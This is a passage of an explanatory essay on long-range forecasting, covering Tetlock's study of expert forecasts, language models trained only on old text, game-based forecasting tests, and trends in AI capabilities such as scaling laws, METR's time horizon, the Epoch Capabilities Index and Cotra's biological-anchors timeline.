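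Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have some chance of success, and they say critics can fairly object that the questions were easy and the period calm. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Three countries account for all the nuclear successes, and three of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, so the record contains fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests.

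A different history might also have changed the ranking. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, so they would have kept their lead if it had. But they gave nuclear war only an 11% chance over 25 years, compared with 18% from the others. If such a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. No war occurred, so the forecasters who thought it less likely scored better, as in Sempere's example of rare catastrophes.

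### How many changes, and which ones

The study compares slow variables with each other. It doesn't test whether people can forecast a regime better than the events within it. Nobody asked the forecasters whether proliferation would speed up or how many borders would move, so the study has no regime forecast to compare with the forecasts for particular countries.

Adding up the published average 25-year probabilities for all 23 candidates on either list gives a rough estimate of how many new nuclear powers each group expected. The specialists expected about 3.8 and the non-specialists about 4.0. The actual number was three. Since the two totals were almost the same, the specialists' advantage came from knowing where proliferation would happen.

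The same calculation gives about 7.7 expected border changes for specialists and 8.0 for non-specialists, both close to the nine that happened. But on average both groups gave a probability of only about 40% to the changes that did happen, so they knew much less about which borders would move. This fits the idea that a forecaster can know how often something will happen without knowing where.

These totals are weak evidence, however. Each subject provides only one total, and errors for different countries can cancel out by luck. The question writers had also picked plausible candidates, which gave the forecasters a hint. Most importantly, predicting either total didn't require foreseeing a shift, because nuclear weapons kept spreading slowly.

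Some forecasters judged both the general situation and specific events well. One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The specialist also expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested within about a year, and North Korea after nine. Tetlock and colleagues picked this example after they knew the outcome, but it shows that understanding a general situation can also help someone predict specific events.

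### Broad forecasts judged in hindsight

The best-known long-range forecasts in politics usually lack probabilities. In 1919 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that the Treaty of Versailles would do nothing to make the defeated countries into good neighbours, and that "great privation and great risks to society" were now unavoidable. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast calls this perhaps the classic example of an accurate long-term prediction.

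Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement, and that many critics of the treaty may later have supported appeasement. If so, Keynes was right about the regime but could not have forecast its main events. But readers remember his book because the danger he described came true, so to judge how often such warnings are right, we would also need to look at the ones that have been forgotten.

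In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 25 or more countries might come to have nuclear weapons. Sixty years later there were nine, so he had overestimated the general pace of proliferation.

Poast also discusses the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to war and violence on a scale not seen since 1945. Western and central European powers did not go back to fighting one another. However, Mearsheimer had assumed in a footnote that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate", but a conditional forecast whose condition never occurs is neither right nor wrong. Poast argues more convincingly that policymakers need conditional forecasts, because they want to know what would raise or lower a risk as well as how large it is.

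Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, made a more recent forecast of a shift. In 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing political instability in the United States and western Europe. For the United States, he pointed to slow-moving causes such as stagnant wages, rising inequality and a surplus of highly educated people. He also noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might come around 2020. He did not predict particular protests or elections. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev reported that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

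Turchin got the direction right, but it is hard to say how much credit he deserves. His letter gave no threshold for "growing instability" and no numerical probability, and he helped choose the measure he later used to grade himself. A much simpler rule, that unrest peaks every fifty years, also pointed to 2020, so the success doesn't show that the slow drivers improved the forecast. Three peaks are also too few to establish a cycle.

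### Language models that know only old text

New long-range tests are slow to produce results. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had outcomes for only its first set of questions when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the 25-year study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasts, but notes that it is evidence only about humans. The blog's ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them.

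Researchers have begun to build such models by training them from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. In principle, this allows a backtest with a lead time of almost a century.

As a first attempt, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the "On This Day" feature of the New York Times and calculated the surprise of each one, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to the text. A passage with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. They divided each description's surprise by its length and averaged the results for each decade. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for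 events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Most of the surprise may have nothing to do with foresight, so this curve may be a poor measure of how foresight declines with lead time. The surprise at a description is the log score with its sign reversed, so we can split it as before into the surprise from the regime, from the event given the regime, and from the exact words given the event.

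Suppose a model from 1930 is scored on an 80-letter description of a particular space mission. It gives a 1 in 4 chance that people will travel in space by 1970, which adds 2 bits to its loss. If they do, it gives this mission a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which adds 10 bits, and the wording adds another 80. The total is 92 bits, or 1.15 per letter. A model that was certain of space travel would score 90 bits, or 1.13 per letter. Knowing the regime in advance would barely change the result, and new names and technical terms could easily hide the difference.

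The levelling off is just as hard to interpret. Events 80 years ahead may be no harder to foresee than events 30 years ahead, or most of the vocabulary that would puzzle a reader from 1930 may have already appeared by the 1960s.

Comparing an older model with a modern one removes some of these problems. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) did this with descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using a model trained on text up to 1913. The older model's surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rose for events after 1913, while the modern model's stayed comparatively flat. So the rise was not simply due to later descriptions being harder for every model to predict. But this result only confirms that the older model lacks information about later events.

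*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows more directly what surprise measures. Liu trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books that seemed to date from before 1840, then tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Surprise rose gradually from a low in the 1770s, with no jump at 1840. It was already higher in the 1820s and 1830s because the court chronicles that made up most of the Qing material ended in 1820. When Liu added later court records to a smaller version of the model, the increase shrank from 33% to 16%, and the two versions' surprise diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. Surprise therefore depended on which records the model had read, even for years before the cutoff, when no foresight was needed.

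Asking the model directly is more revealing, but the answers are hard to score. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Talkie's answer about a second world war was that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also included a warning that a spark might set off a conflict at any moment, with China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Because it points both ways, it could be scored as right or wrong whatever had happened. The model's answer about 2026 described steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Fast liners in 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so this answer probably draws on older books instead of extending the trends of 1930.

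### Later knowledge leaks into the training data

A backtest is valid only if the outcomes are hidden from the method, which is hard to ensure with millions of old pages. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and later editors add introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues also found that modern systems for transcribing scans can insert present-day facts into the text. Despite their filters, an early version of Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The larger version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its answer about a second world war is not a valid test of forecasting, even though it was wrong.

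Liu's first attempt shows how such mistakes happen. A program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When the resulting model was given the reign names up to 1840, it continued with the next one. Liu then dated the books again and deleted suspicious paragraphs, but a search with different keywords still found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

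Training a model to answer questions can also expose it to modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on answers made almost entirely of words from a single passage written before 1914.

Leakage does more damage to a regime question than to most event questions. A model that has read about one battle spoils the question about that battle and perhaps a few others, but a single footnote mentioning the United Nations or the Cold War can reveal the answer to the only regime question in the test.

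Modern models can't replace models trained on old text, because they have memorised what happened. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy grew at an annual rate above 2% in that quarter. Most modern models could identify which years had strong growth. But models that could not have seen most of the answers also did better than chance in some cases. Given one strong quarter and one weak one, the best of them ranked the strong one higher for growth 64% of the time, because its general assumptions about dates happened to match the periods of growth. A score above 50% therefore proves neither memory nor foresight. It should be compared with the scores of models that could not have seen the answers to the same questions.

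Checking whether a suspect model forecasts better is also an unreliable way to detect leakage. In the same study, memory could have reduced forecast error by a few per cent, but the study had only enough data to reliably detect reductions of about 9% or more.

### What a test of regimes would look like

A proper test would ask a model trained on old text for probabilities about regimes and about events within them, over the same period. The hardest part is choosing the questions. A researcher today who asks a 1930 model about the growth of air travel has already picked something that changed. To avoid this, they could take every series in a statistical yearbook from 1930, such as air passengers, coal output and school enrolment, and ask whether each will grow at least twice as fast over the next 25 years as over the previous 25. Many of the answers would be "no", so a model that always predicted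 upheaval would score badly.

Each series would also need an event question that doesn't merely restate the regime. For air travel, the question might be whether an American airline will open the first regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane within the same 25 years. With conditional probabilities for each event, the researcher could split the log score as before.

To keep wording from dominating the result, the researcher should offer two short answers, such as "yes" and "no", and compare their probabilities. Arunkumar and colleagues do something similar with models given central-bank documents. They also measure each model's bias towards one answer without the document, and subtract it. Another check would be to ask each question in its opposite form too.

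One cutoff year would still provide only one set of closely related regimes. Liu trained three small models with the same design but different cutoffs, and the same approach could provide tests starting in 1880, 1900 and 1920. The baseline for each test would simply extend the existing trend. Separate recall questions would check for leakage. Luo and colleagues checked this way by asking their model to explain events after its cutoff and give the year.

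A poor result would be hard to interpret for now because the models are weak. Levine and colleagues trained a modern counterpart to Talkie with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse on standard tests, even after they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. If such a model failed to foresee the growth of air travel, a well-informed person in 1930 might still have foreseen it. Levine and colleagues plan to train much larger models and measure how forecasting changes with size and lead time.

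### Games that can start again

Real history happens only once, so nobody can tell whether an event that didn't happen had a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Tetlock and colleagues call this the deepest shortcoming of their study and suggest simulations as a remedy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts the game's state 30 to 210 turns later. The computer then continues the game and scores the forecasts.

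Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The second figure is slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. On questions about quantities, such as the number of cities, the models' error was almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30.

Because the game can restart from a saved position, a researcher could play the same start a hundred times with different random numbers to see how predictable the regime and its events were. Lee and colleagues list this as future work. Suppose the strongest civilisation at turn 60 comes to dominate in 95 of 100 games, but captures a certain rival's capital by turn 150 in only 40. Even a forecaster who gave exactly these probabilities would have an expected Brier score of about 0.05 on the first question and 0.24 on the second. The higher score on the second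 question would come entirely from the game's randomness, not from a forecasting mistake.

Researchers can also change one thing in a saved game and see what happens. In small trials, Lee and colleagues gave a civilisation 500 extra gold or switched its government to a republic, then scored forecasts for the altered game. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a forecaster understands what drives a regime, by changing only that driver.

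Tests in the games have found a weakness in forecasting regime shifts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared 28 models on questions about quantities in the game. When forecasting 30 turns ahead, models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. The reversal appeared for treasuries, territory, population and cities, which can collapse, but not for the number of technologies, which rarely falls.

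To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues created 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a health measure brought them down. The models saw only the rising phase, as unlabelled numbers. More capable models again did worse, but they did better when the growth before the same kind of fall was linear. In the exponential case, they had recognised the trend and raised their high-end estimates to follow it, so they were further off when the trend broke.

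The same pattern appeared in tests on US measles records from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead, when many outbreaks had passed their peak. Merrill and colleagues did not select these seasons for dramatic collapses, so this is stronger evidence than their tests on housing bubbles and hyperinflation.

A model can identify a possible regime change and still forecast poorly. In a forecast of Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, the more capable models became more accurate than the others when they were given the country and start date. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge, but the models may have reproduced data about the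 pandemic from their training.

The game's yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem. More capable models still did better on them at long lead times, because forecasts of 1,000 and a billion get the same score if the question is only whether the number will exceed 500. Someone testing foresight about a regime shift should therefore ask for a range of values as well as a yes or no.

These results may not carry over to real politics or research. Freeciv has fixed rules and programmed opponents, and the yes-or-no questions came from only 11 games. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may handle broken trends better.

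## Predicting AI capabilities: overall trends and single tasks

Some of the most accurate forecasts in AI are of the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can estimate this error for a model they haven't trained yet by extrapolating from much smaller ones. They have had far less success forecasting whether the new model will be able to do a particular task.

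### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the loss, is the negative log score averaged over many tokens. A model with a loss of L typically gave the actual next token a probability of about e^(−L).

Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used for training. Kaplan and colleagues popularised them for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022. For computing power C, a simple version is

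L(C) = E + a × C^(−b).

E is the prediction error that would remain with any amount of computing, because text is not perfectly predictable. The developer estimates E, a and b from small training runs.

Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, have losses of 3.70, 3.11 and 2.70. A curve with E = 1.70, a = 2 and b = 0.15 fits them. The losses above the floor are 2.00, 1.41 and 1.00, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies this part by 0.71. After two more tenfold increases, it would be 0.50, giving a forecast loss of 2.20 for a model trained with 10,000 units. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 6.7% to 11%. Because this model would use 100 times as much computing power as the largest one trained so far, small errors in the measured losses can noticeably change the forecast. If the third loss were 2.72 instead of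 2.70, the same method would forecast 2.28.

In Lorenz's terms, this is a prediction of the second kind. It describes what will happen if someone trains a model with 10,000 units by the same method, but it has no date. The predicted quantity is also an average over so many tokens that the noise in single predictions nearly disappears.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that the loss of large language models is predictable, but some of their abilities surprise even their developers. The same year, Wei and colleagues called such abilities *emergent*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability is emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Its examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. If abilities really appear this way, the performance of small models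 does not help predict them.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abrupt gains in AI capabilities may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. As models grow, the error rate per step halves from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The share of fully correct answers then goes from almost zero to 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53%. This score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps, even though the share of correct steps improves steadily.

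Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that the underlying skill need not jump, but a forecaster who wants to know when models will complete the whole task still has to predict the leap. In a proof, for example, one fatal error makes the whole answer wrong, even if the other steps are good.

### How a steady rise becomes a jump

The same thing happens on tests without multiple steps, because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Statisticians often use log-odds, which have no such limits. If p is the share of correct answers, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows a model family whose log-odds rise by 1 every year.

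| Year | Log-odds | Correct answers | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | – |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 7 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |

The score rises by 11 points in the first three years and 61 points in the next three, although the pace has not changed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives this as one reason his own forecasts were too slow. He had not fully taken in that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, the same step from 2% to 4% is equivalent to going from 10% to 18.5%, or from 50% to 67%.

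Switching to log-odds helps only once models have started to get some answers right. Suppose a model gets 0 out of 100. This result has a 16% chance if the model's log-odds of answering correctly are −4, and a 97% chance if they are −8. If the log-odds rise by one unit a year, the model family would reach 50% in four years in the first case and eight in the second. A forecaster who knew the exact pace of progress could therefore still be wrong by years about when models will reach 50% on this task.

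Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a plausible wrong answer 40%. A larger model might raise these to 35% and 45%. The probability of the right answer has improved smoothly, but the model's top answer is still wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which can't be inferred from the average loss.

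### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed that the problem goes beyond the choice of metric. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with loss. The scores stayed close to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, scores fall as models get larger, or fall and then rise. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it.

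Many researchers now forecast in two steps, first from computing power to loss and then from loss to the task score. The second step might work when the models have learned from the same data. In 2025, *Small-Scale Experiments* reported that such models had corresponding abilities at the same loss, even if their designs differed. A developer can keep the data fixed across its own test runs, but someone comparing models from different companies can't.

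*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple power law in computing power, but the pattern frequently breaks down when models come from many sources. Companies can also make a test look more predictable by training on tasks that resemble it. Some researchers look for groups of tasks that do scale predictably, which is useful but also lets a forecaster build a good record by choosing those tasks. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

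Forecasters can still predict some task scores accurately. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on one mathematics test but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates most of these times by paying professionals to try the tasks and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR runs the model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in the log-odds table, that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the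 task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A forecaster who knows a model's time horizon still can't tell which tasks it can do. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the horizon would have given GPT-5 about a 50% chance on each of these tasks, although the outcome was practically certain for most of them.

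METR originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The old set had given 165 days for the same period. A forecaster extrapolating two years ahead would predict 48-fold growth with a doubling time of 131 days, but 21-fold growth with 165 days.

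The horizon of any single model is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Professionals had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

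METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. However, an error of 2.3 times would still shift a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

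In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

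### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index solves a different problem: benchmarks become too easy so quickly that no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. For each score they assumed that

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that fit all the scores best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each of them.

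The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI's published version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2 per point, a model at 140 points would score 12% and one at 160 would score 88%. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the best models would gain those 20 points in about 17 months.

Epoch AI fitted this pace to data available on 1 September 2026. The best score at that point was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. The trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model at that date is 166 to 176. This prediction interval assumes that the trend continues, so it doesn't include the risk of another change of pace.

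The index predicts individual benchmarks fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted model explained 71% of the variation on average. Some of the errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, while several Claude models did worse on a test that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Forecasters can't use an overall trend to predict which skills a company will choose to develop.

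### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began to rise faster in 2024. The analysis started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. Epoch AI compared one straight line through these scores with two lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after.

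A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for each extra number it has to estimate. Lower scores are better. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight one, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random samples from the data, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. There is therefore good evidence that the pace increased, but only weak evidence that the change came in April.

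Ho and colleagues used a similar method and also found a bend in April 2024, but their results give another reason for caution. The speed-up was 1.95 times, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold. In tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

It is also unclear whether the pace changed at one moment. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part, mainly over the next six months. On the three measures that accelerated, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, but several curves that speed up gradually also did well. Nobody could have sorted models into those two groups before the first reasoning models came out.

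*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out a problem with crediting reasoning models for the bend in METR's data. The bend comes in February or March 2024, but OpenAI released the first of these models in September. The method of fitting the lines may explain some of this gap. Epoch AI's two separate lines are 4.7 points apart on the September release date, and lines that have to meet can't include such a jump. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other in about February 2024, when no reasoning model existed.

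But models without reasoning also seem to have improved faster that year. Their highest score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 7.8 points in the eight months to October. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reasoning was not the only cause.

More computing power may not have been the main cause either. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 of their original units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), out of a total of 0.55. A scaling law assumes a fixed training method, so it can't be used to predict a new method that gets more capability from the same computing power.

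### Whether anyone saw it coming

The shift became visible slowly. The first reasoning models scored within the 90% range that Epoch AI's trend line for older models gives for September 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.7, above the range's upper limit of about 139. That was the first clear break by this measure, but nobody could have used the measure then because Ho and colleagues didn't publish it until 2025. One model above the line also isn't enough to establish that a faster pace will last. METR's researchers noted a possible speed-up in March 2025, about a year after the estimated bend.

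Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could yet tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* made a similar compromise. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the paper raised its median forecast to 24 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

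These people made their forecasts after the shift, so the forecasts show how hard the shift was to recognise, not whether anyone had foreseen it. Epoch AI's accounts of the acceleration don't mention any earlier forecast of it. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as the worst case because it fell just before reasoning models appeared. Extrapolation worked tolerably well even then, but it included no forecast of a shift.

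The same thing may have happened again with the recent near-doubling of pace at Anthropic. Infobae reported that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and that it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

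### Whether the trends are smooth by construction

These measures are predictable partly because researchers built them to be smooth. Both trends use record-setting models, so they can never go down. Any series that only rises will lie fairly close to some line, so a close fit is weak evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to plot it. METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours but is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the steps are not equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are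 tenfold increases.

The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. The scale may therefore explain some of the 2024 acceleration that METR reported. It can't explain all of the fast growth, because the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the next nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

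How the index was built doesn't fully explain its results either. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities without using dates or computing power, yet the estimates rise roughly in a line over time. The index also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining tests therefore captured something that single tests missed. But the index and the time horizons both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they may miss the same things.

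Critics consider that blind spot serious. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

OpenAI's internal data support part of the criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, Opus 4.6 had already reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He adds that in OpenAI's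 data, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

Progress on real work was fast at lower success rates. In March, the agents completed 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The task length they could manage at a given success rate in this range had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original long-run trend. Researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as they improved, which would affect the comparison. Still, METR's chart seems to be a better guide to the pace of progress than to the length of real work that AI can complete.

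Neither helps much in predicting how well AI will do a particular job. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Ho and colleagues suggest that when a test draws on an unusual mix of skills, extrapolating from past scores on that test may work better than using the index.

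## AI forecasts made three or more years ahead

Forecasts written years before the acceleration of 2024 may have described the regime it belonged to, even if people recognised the acceleration itself only after it had begun. The most detailed of these forecasts is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors. It is an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It estimates when a developer could first afford the computing power to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

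### From a brain to a date

Cotra began with the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She estimated that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

She then calculated how much computation training would take:

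training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the FLOP per subjective second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. D is the number of these stretches the model needs, which grows with its parameter count. Learning to write grammatical English may need a horizon of about a second, while some abilities that evolution shaped over generations may need years. Cotra thought everything in that range was plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

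Her results for a medium horizon imply a D of about 10^14. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or roughly a working day, the formula gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A horizon a thousand times longer would require a thousand times as much computation.

Three of Cotra's six anchors were based on short, medium and long horizons. Epoch AI describes the other three in a guide to the report. One is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Another is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. The last assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

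The other half of the calculation was an estimate of how much computing power developers could afford. Cotra expected the computing power used for training to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. From then on, the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these assumptions mean that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of about 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3 = 2.4 a year.

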